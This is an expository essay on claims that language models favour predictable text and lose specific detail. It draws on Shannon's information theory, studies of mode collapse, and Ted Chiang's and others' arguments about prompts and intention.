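# Why language models favour expected text and lose surprising, information-rich content

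## What the claim is, and how a language model writes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a reputation for predictable writing. They fall back on stock phrases, give different people much the same answer, and often replace exact words with general ones when they edit a draft. Critics argue that this removes what made a text worth reading. Many of them draw on information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. In this theory, a message informs its receiver only to the extent that the receiver could not have predicted it.

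A very small task shows the habit clearly. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", whether or not the model had a user's earlier chats to draw on. Valparaíso is a good answer, but so are thousands of other cities that the model hardly ever names. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a model gives a few answers far more often than the range of good answers warrants. The same paper mentions a collection of stories from GPT-4, an older model, in which 59% begin with "Once upon a time".

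### Tokens and probabilities

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and OpenAI puts the average in English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words are often a single token, while rarer words are split into several. In Cook's (2025) example from *The difference between tokens and words*, "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). A model therefore has to choose four tokens in a row to write "flugelhorn", and after the first one many other words are still possible.

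At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. These probabilities are called the *next-token distribution*. A *decoding* rule then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely (*greedy* decoding) or by a weighted random draw. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. David Poole (2025), in *Why AI can’t take over creative writing*, compares the weighted draw to pulling words from a hat in which more likely words have more copies.

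The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, a plain weighted draw produces it 9% of the time.

Poole, a computer scientist, concludes from this, as many critics do, that a model of this kind produces roughly what a random person would have written next, which is not what most creative writers want. That may not describe a modern chatbot, because predicting ordinary text is only the first source of its probabilities.

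### How training sets the probabilities

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, solely to predict the next token. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a document in almost any style but is not yet an assistant. All later training is called *post-training*.

Companies rarely publish the full recipe, so the open models are the best place to see one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model first learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other natural sources. A further 100 billion tokens followed, which the team chose to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then a batch that included very long documents. Post-training had three steps:

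- *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on example answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but now the text to predict is a good reply to a request.
- *Preference training* moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. The Olmo team used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other well-known method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback.
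- *Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. For Olmo 3 the rewards came largely from checks that a program can run, such as whether the result of a calculation is right.

For the largest version of Olmo 3 the base training took about 47 days and the post-training about nine.

The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training. The developers of one, Apertus 1.5, put reinforcement learning before DPO. Another, a version of Olmo 3, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on examples. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports using reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before they reply. Critics often use "RLHF" to mean all of these methods together, which makes it hard to know which one they are blaming.

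The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instructions and worked-out reasoning into the later part of base training, to prepare the model for post-training. This complicates the usual way of finding out what post-training does, which is to compare a finished model with its base model as if the base model had seen only text that people wrote for each other.

### Surprisal and entropy

Information theory gives the word "expected" an exact meaning. The *surprisal* of an outcome with probability *p* is

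surprisal = −log₂ *p* bits.

Take a desert where it rains on 1% of days. A forecast of rain has a probability of 0.01 and carries 6.64 bits. A forecast of sun has a probability of 0.99 and carries 0.0145 bits, which is next to nothing, because everybody in the desert assumed as much. *Entropy* is the average surprisal of a source, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

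If rain and sun were equally likely, the average forecast would carry one bit of information, the most possible with two outcomes. The average desert forecast carries much less, but the rare forecast of rain is valuable. A forecaster who announced sun every morning would be right 99% of the time, but listeners would learn nothing. Critics accuse language models of roughly the same fault, favouring expected text and losing the surprising content that carries more information.

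Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The three-token answer above has a surprisal of 1 + 2.32 + 0.15, or about 3.5 bits. Researchers usually average surprisal per token and often report it as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of that average. A text that averages 4 bits per token has a perplexity of 16, the same as if the model scoring it had split the probability equally among 16 tokens at each step.

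The surprisal of a text depends on the probabilities assigned by the reader or model predicting it. A forecast of rain in the desert gives 6.64 bits to a local who expects rain one day in a hundred, but only one bit to a visitor who believes it rains every other day.

### The claim as its proponents make it

In February 2026, Claudio Nastruzzi gave this criticism a name, *semantic ablation*, in an essay in *The Register*, a technology news site. The term means the loss of rare, precise content when a model writes or polishes a text. Nastruzzi describes the loss as happening in several stages and blames greedy decoding and RLHF.

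Wikipedia's volunteers arrived at a similar description while cleaning up articles. *Signs of AI writing*, which is an advice page and not a site policy, attributes the style of chatbots to a "regression to the mean", by which the editors mean a pull towards whatever is statistically likeliest. (Statisticians use the phrase more narrowly, for the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one.) The editors explain that most online writing about famous people is positive and makes them sound important, while odd, specific facts about any one of them are rarer. A model that favours likely text therefore replaces the odd fact with general praise, so the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" may become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is both vaguer and more exaggerated. The editors add that RLHF then adjusts the output towards prose that the broadest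 range of people will find palatable.

The blogger nabeelqu extends the argument to art. *What makes art great* argues that great works are hard to compress, because no short description can replace them, while "slop", the popular word for generic AI output, is easy to compress. On this view, someone who types a few short sentences into an image generator supplies very little information and should not expect to find much in the picture.

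Stech (2026) disputes the pull towards the average. *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* argues that the base model's distribution is wide enough to approximate almost any author, and that preference training then narrows it. If one rater gives an idiosyncratic passage five out of five and another gives it two, it averages 3.5 and loses to a bland passage that everyone gives four. On this account, many such comparisons push the model towards a dialect of its own, some way from average English.

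Stech also thinks the right thing to measure is how badly the model's probabilities fit a particular author's choices, rather than general predictability, since most competent writing is somewhat predictable. The essay is an argument without measurements, as Stech acknowledges, and it appeared on the blog of Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text. Its disagreement with the Wikipedia editors is still useful because the two accounts lead to different predictions. Base models should already write generic text if next-token prediction is enough to cause the problem, but they should be much more varied than the assistants made from them if preference training causes it.

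### Three claims in one

Complaints about AI writing tend to lump several faults together, for example under the word "slop". Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven repetition, seven factual errors and only five how little information the text held for its length. The team then had three professional copy-editors mark up news articles and answers to questions. The editors agreed only slightly more than chance on whether a text was slop overall (0.07 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more, at 0.55, on whether it had low information density. Specific faults are therefore more promising to test than a general verdict on AI prose.

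The claim about lost surprise has three parts:

- **Predictability:** single texts are too easy to predict.
- **Likeness:** many texts, by different people or models, are too much like one another. Researchers call the process *homogenisation*.
- **Lost specifics:** when a model rewrites a text, the author's own details disappear.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Consider two sentences:

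> It was raining, so she took an umbrella.
>
> The ferry left at 6:40 with eleven goats aboard.

Suppose a model writes the umbrella sentence for one user and equally flat sentences about late buses and closed post offices for others. Every text is predictable, but the texts differ and no author has lost anything. Now suppose a thousand people ask for the opening of a story and all of them get the ferry and the goats. Each reader is surprised, and only someone who compared the openings would notice that they are alike. Finally, suppose a writer submits the ferry sentence for polishing and gets back "The tram stopped at noon beside a burning piano." No reader would have predicted that sentence and no other writer received it, but it has replaced the writer's ferry, hour and goats.

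Researchers have made parts of this distinction in their own terms. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, point out that one unusual item doesn't show that a population is varied, since the other ninety-nine can be near-duplicates. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, separates variety within one response from variety across responses, and observes that current models tend to favour variety within a response at the expense of variety across responses. When asked an open question, they put several viewpoints into one balanced answer and give much the same answer to everyone.

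Predictability and likeness do coincide in one case, when answers to a single request are scored with the model's own probabilities. The average surprisal of the answers is then the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, and when that is low, the answers are both predictable and alike. If GPT-5.5 named Valparaíso nine times in ten (an invented figure, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not give a count), each such reply would carry 0.15 bits for anyone who knew the model's probabilities. The same reply would carry 13.3 bits for a person who asks once and thinks 10,000 cities are equally likely. So a study of predictability has to specify who or what is predicting.

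The three parts need different measurements. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tests predictability by computing the perplexity of personal narratives before and after an AI rewrite, using GPT-2, a small older model that had no part in the rewriting. To measure likeness, Boussioux and colleagues compared all 2,628 pairs of 73 websites that students had built with the same AI tool, each for a different business. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) comes closest to testing for lost specifics. It measures what share of the numerals and capitalised terms in scientific abstracts remains after models rewrite them. This count misses details that are neither numbers nor names, so two human raters also compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, and both independently noted the loss of specific details.

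## What Shannon's theory says about surprise, and what it leaves out

Claude Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories on the practical problem of reproducing at one end of a line a message that somebody chose at the other. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon treated each message as one choice from a set of possible messages. An engineer has to build a system that can send any of them, because nobody knows in advance which one the sender will pick. The meaning of the messages makes no difference to that job, and Shannon set it aside on the first page.

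### Choice, probability and compression

If every message in the set is equally likely, the information in a choice is the base-2 logarithm of the number of messages. A sender with 16 possible telegrams conveys 4 bits by choosing one, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it.

In most real choices, some options are more likely than others, so Shannon set three requirements for a general measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly as the probabilities change, grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and give the same result if someone splits one choice into two steps. For example, picking among options with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to tossing a fair coin and, if it lands tails, choosing between two options with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Either way, the uncertainty is 1.46 bits. Entropy, the average surprisal, is the only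 measure that meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

Shannon put more weight on what entropy is good for, which is finding the limit of compression. One of the paper's examples is a source that produces four letters with unequal probabilities:

| Letter | Probability | Surprisal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
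| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

Common letters have short codes, and the length of each code equals the letter's surprisal. The average is 1.75 binary digits per letter, compared with 2 if all the codes were the same length. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits, and Shannon proved that no code can have a lower average and still let the receiver recover the message. Messages from a more predictable source can be compressed more.

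Shannon also showed that a random process can imitate English. For one sample, he took a word from a book, opened the book elsewhere, read on until the word appeared again and wrote down the word that followed it. He then repeated the process with the new word. The result includes the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which nearly makes sense. A language model also picks each word based on what came before, but it uses far more than one preceding word. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a model as a source in Shannon's sense, with an entropy rate in bits per word.

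### Guessing English one letter at a time

Printed English is far more complicated than the four-letter source above, and nobody knows its true probabilities. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon got around this by having people predict the text, since anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about which letters and words tend to follow which.

In the simplest version of Shannon's guessing experiment, a person guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage. The experimenter confirmed or corrected the guess, and the person then guessed the next letter with all the text so far in view. In a passage about a reading lamp in a dim room, the person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, counting spaces. Most of the mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where many continuations were still possible.

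In another version, the person kept guessing until they got the letter right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. One test sentence began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The person got 79 of its 102 characters on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight. In "reverse", the first R took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the last four letters took five in total.

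If we replace each letter with the number of guesses it took, the sentence becomes a string of mostly 1s. Someone who would make the same guesses in the same order could turn the numbers back into the sentence, so the information in the numbers is an upper limit on the information in the text. That limit is low, because a string of mostly 1s contains little information. Shannon used a longer argument to get a lower limit from the same counts. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the two limits came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

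If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. *Redundancy* is the share of this maximum that a language gives up by being predictable:

redundancy = 1 − (actual entropy ÷ maximum entropy).

Shannon's round figures were one bit per letter and a redundancy of roughly 75%. The limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits correspond to redundancies of 87% and 73%. The estimate in his 1948 paper was only 50% because it ignored patterns longer than about eight letters. All these numbers come from small samples, and the main experiment used a single biography of Thomas Jefferson. Shannon noted that people generally do somewhat worse at guessing newspapers, scientific work and poetry.

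Even good human prose is mostly predictable, letter by letter. Much of this predictability comes from spelling and grammar, which no critic wants writers to abandon. So the complaint about language models has to be that their text is more predictable than it needs to be, or that it is predictable where an author should have made a choice.

### What redundancy is for

The 1948 estimate implies that a telegraph company could have saved about half its transmission time by coding English efficiently. But on a noisy line, the receiver needs redundancy to repair mistakes. Someone who reads "the metting is at 4" can easily correct the spelling, but if the 4 arrives as a 7, the reader cannot detect the error from the rest of the sentence. Careful writers therefore add redundancy where a mistake would have serious consequences, for example by giving both the day of the week and the date.

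Engineers add redundancy systematically. Shannon's paper includes a code by Richard Hamming that sends digits in blocks of seven. Four of the digits carry the message, and the other three are calculated from those four. Anyone who knows the rule can predict these three, but they let the receiver find and correct any single wrong digit in the block.

Noise also forced Shannon to define how much information actually gets through. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. It is tempting to say that 990 bits get through, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. Shannon subtracted the uncertainty that remains about the original message after the signal has arrived, which is 81 bits a second in this case, leaving 919. If the noise is so bad that each digit received is no better than a coin toss, half of them will still be right by luck, but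 the answer is zero, as it should be. The general quantity is now known as *mutual information*:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them, the mutual information, is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average.

Readers also make errors when they skim, misread, or lack background. In his introduction to Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a fuller theory would have to include the capacity of the audience. He guessed that an overloaded audience misses the excess and also becomes confused about the rest (reprinted in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*). Weaver was reasoning by analogy and had no measurements, but his guess is still a good reason to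 doubt that the text with the most information per word is the best.

### Surprise without value, and value without surprise

The critics' argument assumes that surprising text is worth more, but Shannon's theory shows only that it carries more information. In his book with Shannon, Weaver warned that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. If a sender chooses between two equally likely messages, the word "Yes" and the whole King James Bible, either choice conveys one bit, because information in this sense depends on what the sender could have said. Weaver even thought it misleading to credit a single message with an amount of information, since the measure describes the whole situation in which the sender chooses.

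Random text is the clearest counterexample. Shannon printed a sample in which each character is drawn at random from the 26 letters and the space. It begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Each character carries about 4.75 bits, the maximum possible with 27 symbols, so 200 characters carry about 950 bits. The same length of English carries roughly 200 bits by Shannon's round figure, and between 120 and 260 by his limits. The random text has several times as much information as the English, but a reader learns nothing from it.

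Misprints are a smaller case of the same thing. Changing "eleven goats" to "eleven gxats" raises the surprisal of the sentence. Weaver distinguished between desirable uncertainty, which comes from the sender's freedom of choice, and undesirable uncertainty, which comes from noise. Both raise the entropy of the received message, so the part due to noise has to be subtracted to find the useful information. This can't be done with only a score of total surprisal, such as perplexity.

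Highly predictable words can also be valuable. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gives the example of "I'm sorry". Millions of people have said it, and as a string of words it is statistically unremarkable, but a sincere apology still matters to the person who receives it. Chiang says much the same of a child's fan letter to an athlete, which would probably look like countless others and is precious because the child means it. An apology does carry information in Shannon's sense if the listener did not know whether one was coming. But that information lies in the fact that a particular person apologised, and the predictability of the wording is irrelevant to it.

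Literature should be the best case for surprise. Shannon named two extremes of English prose: Basic English, which has only 850 words and is highly redundant, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which enlarges the vocabulary and "is alleged to achieve a compression of semantic content". Uhlmann builds a theory of literary value on this remark in *Shannon's Information Theory, AI, and Fiction*. According to this theory, writing with low redundancy avoids formulas and expresses something that no other words could. Genre fiction, which readers enjoy partly because they recognise the formula, should therefore be the easiest for AI to imitate, and the work of a writer such as the Aboriginal Australian novelist Alexis Wright the hardest.

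Uhlmann tested this by giving the first paragraph of Wright's *Praiseworthy* to Hyperwrite, a commercial tool whose makers claim it can mimic any writer's style, and asking for texts on three subjects, including how emus came to lay their eggs. Wright's paragraph opens with a twist on "Once upon a time", followed by repeated self-corrections in which each phrase undercuts the one before with sharp irony. Hyperwrite's texts were coherent and well written, but they did not reproduce the fairy-tale formula, used self-correction only in their opening sentences, and had a light, humorous tone instead.

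Uhlmann calls the essay speculative, and it covers one tool and one paragraph and doesn't measure redundancy. Its details also fit the theory less well than they seem to. Wright's opening relies on redundancy, because it works only if the reader knows the stock phrase. One fault Uhlmann found in the emu text was a jarring surprise, since it described the eggs as massive and later as small. The imitation lacked the right surprises, and a measure of redundancy can't identify which surprises are right.

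### Attempts to measure information that matters

People objected early on that Shannon's theory leaves out meaning. At the Macy conferences, where scientists debated these ideas in the mid-twentieth century, Donald MacKay argued that meaning is essential to information. Uhlmann recounts that MacKay called Shannon's kind "selective information" and contrasted it with "structural information", which requires meaning and context. Others have tried to measure something closer to what a reader cares about.

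**Semantic information.** In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by how many possible situations it rules out. For example, a shop may or may not be open, sell stamps or take cards, which makes eight possible situations. If all eight have the same weight, "The shop is open" rules out four and carries one bit. "The shop is open and sells stamps" rules out six and carries two bits. "The shop is open or it isn't" rules out none and carries zero bits, which seems right.

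The contradiction "The shop is open and it isn't" rules out all eight situations, so it counts as the most informative statement possible, with an infinite number of bits. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result and explained that such a sentence is too informative to be true. A detailed falsehood also scores higher than a modest truth. One could count only true statements, but then somebody has to know which statements are true before measuring anything.

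Another approach is to measure the **mutual information** between the message and whatever the reader wants to know, which is how much the message reduces the uncertainty about it. If the reader wants to know whether a late bus runs on Sundays, a timetable scores well and the 200 random characters score zero. This approach requires somebody to fix the question, and the probability of each answer, in advance. That is reasonable for a timetable, but people read essays and novels partly to come across questions they did not have before.

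**Bayesian surprise.** In the 2000s Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who were studying what attracts attention, proposed to measure how far a message changes the receiver's beliefs. For each hypothesis *h*, compare its probability before the message *m* with its probability afterwards:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | m) log₂ [P(h | m) ÷ P(h)].

If a driver thinks a bridge is as likely to be open as closed, a reliable report that it is closed produces one bit of Bayesian surprise. If the driver was already 90% sure it was closed, the same report produces only 0.15 bits. Itti and Baldi used television static as an illustration. Nobody can predict the next frame dot by dot, so its surprisal is very high. But after a few seconds the viewer has concluded that there is no programme to watch, and further frames do not change that belief.

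The distance a message moves the receiver's beliefs comes closest to the ordinary sense of learning something from a text. If the receiver's probabilities are accurate, the average of this measure over all possible messages equals the mutual information between message and hypotheses. However, a convincing lie moves beliefs as far as the truth does. The measure also gives a change of mind about something trivial the same weight as one about something important.

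Calculating any of these quantities requires knowledge of the world, the reader's question or the reader's beliefs. Perplexity is much more convenient for researchers because it requires only the text and a model to score it.

### Old to the model, new to the reader

Surprisal depends on who is predicting, as with the rain forecast in the desert. Shannon's 1948 paper gives the more extreme example of a machine that calculates the digits of π. A receiver who can run the same calculation on a second machine learns nothing from the digits and doesn't need them sent, while one who treats them as random gets 3.32 bits from each digit.

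A language model is trained on far more text than any person has read. If that text often included the fact that water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, the model will give the number a high probability, so a sentence stating the fact will have little surprisal for the model. The same sentence is news to a climber who had assumed 100 °C, and it explains why pasta takes longer to cook there. In the sentence "My sister's dog is called Bishop", the model would give the name a low probability, but everyone in the family already knows it.

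So a text can be easy for a model to predict and still be full of things its reader didn't know, as encyclopedia articles often are. Low perplexity in AI text is evidence about its style and about the information already encoded in the scoring model, but it doesn't by itself show that readers learned less.

### The prompt argument

Critics have a better argument that does not depend on surprise being good in itself. If a language model always picks its most likely token, anyone with an exact copy of the model could regenerate the whole text from the prompt, word for word, just as the mental twin could turn a string of guess counts back into a sentence. The text would therefore give that person no information beyond what was in the prompt.

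The computer scientist Clayton Ramsey reached a similar conclusion in the 2025 essay "I'd rather read the prompt". Ramsey teaches, and was used to getting verbose answers that students had evidently copied from a chatbot. As a test, Ramsey gave Google's Gemini the opening of the essay and asked it to write the rest. Ramsey shortened one 22-word sentence in the output to "Perhaps people do it for efficiency." Ramsey concluded that the output "has less substance than the prompt", a line quoted in *The human input is more interesting*.

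Information theory has a theorem that supports part of this, the *data processing inequality*. Let X be what the author has in mind, Y the prompt and Z the text that the model generates. The argument goes as follows:

1. The author puts some of X into Y.
2. The model writes Z from Y and has no other access to the author's mind. Someone who already has the prompt therefore learns nothing further about X by reading the text.
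3. So the prompt and the text together contain exactly as much information about X as the prompt alone.
4. The text alone can't contain more than the prompt and the text together.
5. Therefore I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y): the text can say no more about the author's intention than the prompt did.

Choosing tokens at random doesn't avoid this. It makes the text less predictable, but the extra surprise is unrelated to X, so it is noise relative to what the author intended.

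Suppose a manager turns down an invitation for one of eight equally likely reasons, four of which concern family. The manager prompts a model with "decline politely, family matter", which narrows eight reasons to four and so carries one bit about the real reason. The model writes a warm 200-word email about a daughter's school play. The play is specific and unexpected, the kind of detail that critics say AI prose lacks. But the model made it up, and even if a school play is among the four family reasons, it will be the right one only a quarter of the time. A reader who knows how the email was written still has only one bit about the real reason, and one who takes it at face value believes something that is probably false.

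Chiang makes the corresponding argument about art. Chiang roughly estimates that a writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to make the remaining choices, either by taking something like an average of other writers' choices, which is bland, or by mimicking one writer, which is derivative. Speaking to TU Dresden, a German university, Chiang called the result "a dilution of intention".

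By Shannon's figures of one bit per character and 5.5 characters per word, including the space, the story holds roughly 55,000 bits and the prompt roughly 550. If the generated story is as dense as ordinary English, about 99% of its information did not come from the person who asked for it. This calculation treats all choices as equal, which they aren't. Chiang anticipates the reply that a prompt contains the important choices, and answers that the small ones matter just as much. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with another of the same meaning and keep the book as entertaining.

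### What reaches the text by other routes

The inequality applies only if everything the author contributes goes through the prompt. Chats, files and earlier drafts that the model has seen count as part of the prompt, and a long conversation can contain a great deal of intention. People also contribute by choosing among outputs. Chiang describes how the film director Bennett Miller used detailed prompts and repeated revisions to generate more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and exhibited twenty. Picking twenty images out of a hundred thousand can convey up to 271 bits, about as much as 50 words of English at Shannon's rate, in addition to what the prompts convey. Chiang accepts that someone who works this way may deserve to be called an artist, but thinks companies have little reason to build tools that demand so much effort. Matteo Wong replied within days, in *Ted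 Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), that AI art is real, though not revolutionary.

A more basic limit is that X stands only for the author's intention, not for everything a reader might want to know. If someone asks a model why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, the question doesn't contain the answer. The explanation, that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, comes from the model's training data. A reader who didn't know this can learn it from the output but not from the prompt. "Just send me the prompt" is therefore a sensible request when the output is a padded email, but a poor one when it is a researched answer, unless the reader is willing to run the model and check the result.

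This reply only works if the facts are right. *Show Us the Prompts* (Quillette, 2026) recounts how a university rector had AI write a speech for the start of the academic year. The speech consisted of platitudes and four quotations, three of which were made up. The article adds that such fabrications have become rarer as models have improved.

The prompt itself may also be of little use to the reader. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the data processing inequality, though correct, fits badly with practice, because processing often makes data more useful. Its example is BERT, an early language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The numbers contain the same information about any task as the sentences, but other programs get much better results from the numbers. The paper shows that the inequality no longer holds if information is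 defined as what a particular agent with limited knowledge can learn. Likewise, someone who reads no Polish will learn more about a Polish author's intentions from a machine translation than from the original, although the translation contains no more information.

How much the prompt argument matters therefore depends on what the reader wants from the text. It is strongest for Ramsey's students. A teacher sets a question to find out what the student understands, and if the student pastes it into a model and submits the reply, the teacher gets back a processed version of the question. The argument hardly matters for a manual or an encyclopedia entry. Opinion essays are harder to place. *Quillette* cites the commentator Richard Hanania, who says it shouldn't matter if a brilliant young thinker's work turns out to be entirely machine-generated. The *Quillette* writer enjoys AI poems and jokes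 but loses interest in a persuasive essay on finding out that a machine wrote it. This may be because readers of such an essay can judge the arguments for themselves but also want evidence that a person who knows the subject thought it through and came to this view. The prompt limits how much of that evidence there can be.

The inequality also applies when a writer gives the model a full draft to polish. The polished version can contain as much information about the writer's intention as the draft, but no more. Shannon proved that a process loses no information if a second process can undo it. Correcting "metting" to "meeting" removes a typing error but nothing the writer meant to say. Changing "eleven goats" to "some animals" does lose information, because the new phrase fits many possible originals and a reader who sees only that phrase can't tell which one the writer used.

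## What next-word training and word selection do on their own

Whether a language model writes "eleven goats" or "some animals" depends on the probabilities it has learned and on the decoding rule that uses them to pick each token. The training objective rewards accurate probabilities for unlikely words as well as likely ones, so learning to predict words does not necessarily make a model write predictable ones.

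### What prediction training aims at

During base training and supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the model to make each token that comes next in a real text more probable. Over many texts this reduces the average surprisal of the real tokens, which researchers call the *cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

Here p(x) is how often x comes next in the source, and q(x) is the model's probability for it. Cross-entropy is always the sum of two parts:

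cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the source, which training can't change. KL(p ‖ q), the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, is the average number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities q differ from the source's probabilities p. It is zero if q equals p for every x and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model gives every continuation, common or rare, exactly the probability it has in the source.

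In the desert where it rains on 1% of days, a model that gives rain a 1% probability has a cross-entropy of 0.081 bits, which equals the entropy of the weather. A model that gives rain a 50% probability has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. A model that rules out rain does very well until the first wet day, when its surprisal is infinite, so this kind of training would heavily penalise the forecaster who announces sun every morning.

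If a source forecasts rain on 1% of days, a model that matched it perfectly and drew tokens at random from its own probabilities would do the same. Its output would be as varied as the source, and it would mention unusual facts just as often. This conflicts with the Wikipedia editors' explanation that a model replaces unusual facts with general praise because praise is more common. An imperfect model might not have learned which fact belongs to which person, but random draws would then credit an inventor with the wrong invention more often than they would leave the invention out.

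The training objective penalises errors about rare events only lightly, though. If the true chance of rain is 1% and a model puts it at 0.1%, its cross-entropy is 0.101 bits, only 0.02 above the minimum. Real models never reach the minimum, so it matters whether they overestimate or underestimate rare events.

### Which way imperfect models miss

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This probability, called the *collision* of a distribution, is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If 70% of people answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no, the collision is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The *collision ratio* R divides the model's collision by that of the people or texts it should resemble. R is 1 when the model has the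 right amount of variety, higher when it repeats itself too much, and lower when its answers are too varied. At an R of 2, the model has half as many effective choices as it should.

A model trained on a limited sample will come out differently each time, depending on which examples were in the sample. Skobelev and colleagues show that the average ratio over many such training runs is

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) ÷ C(p),

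where C(p) is the collision of the target. Variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another. Bias is the gap between their average and the target. Alignment is twice the sum, over all answers, of the target probability times the bias. It is positive if the models overrate answers that are already common and negative if they underrate them. Three ways of getting the survey question wrong show how the terms interact:

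| Model's probability of "yes" (target 70%) | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in half the runs, 60% in the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 90% in every run | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| 50% in every run | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.86 |

Variance and squared bias can only raise the ratio, towards repetition. Alignment can raise or lower it and can outweigh the other two terms, so a shortage of training data does not necessarily make a model repetitive.

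The paper also proves that the error must shrink as the model improves:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q),

with the KL divergence in *nats* (one nat is 1.44 bits). The proof treats two independent answers as a single draw of a pair. The collision gap can't be larger than the distance between the two distributions over pairs, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance by the KL divergence. Since the KL divergence is exactly the part of the cross-entropy that training can remove, a model that gets close enough to the minimum must also have roughly the right variety.

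"Close enough" is hard to achieve for long texts, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 after 100 tokens. Two collisions can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond that length.

In the first of three experiments, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages whose true probabilities they knew, and trained 10,000 small models on each, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. One set of models started from random settings and was too varied with the least data, 32,000 sequences, but too repetitive at most sample sizes. The other set started out favouring 32 common tokens, and its average ratio was still about 4.5 after training on only 500 sequences. Alignment made the repetition worse only in a middle range of sample sizes, and never accounted for more than 31% of it.

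The second experiment used real people's answers to two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. The prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, education and region, and asked four small chat models for that person's answer to a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they gave the same answer far more often than people with those traits do. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real answers with the ordinary next-token objective. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio away from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

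A model can have a ratio of 1 even if its answers are wrong. For example, a model that said yes 30% of the time would have the same collision as people who say yes 70% of the time. But the models' answers did move towards people's. The median share of probability on the wrong answers fell from 32–76% to 6–11%.

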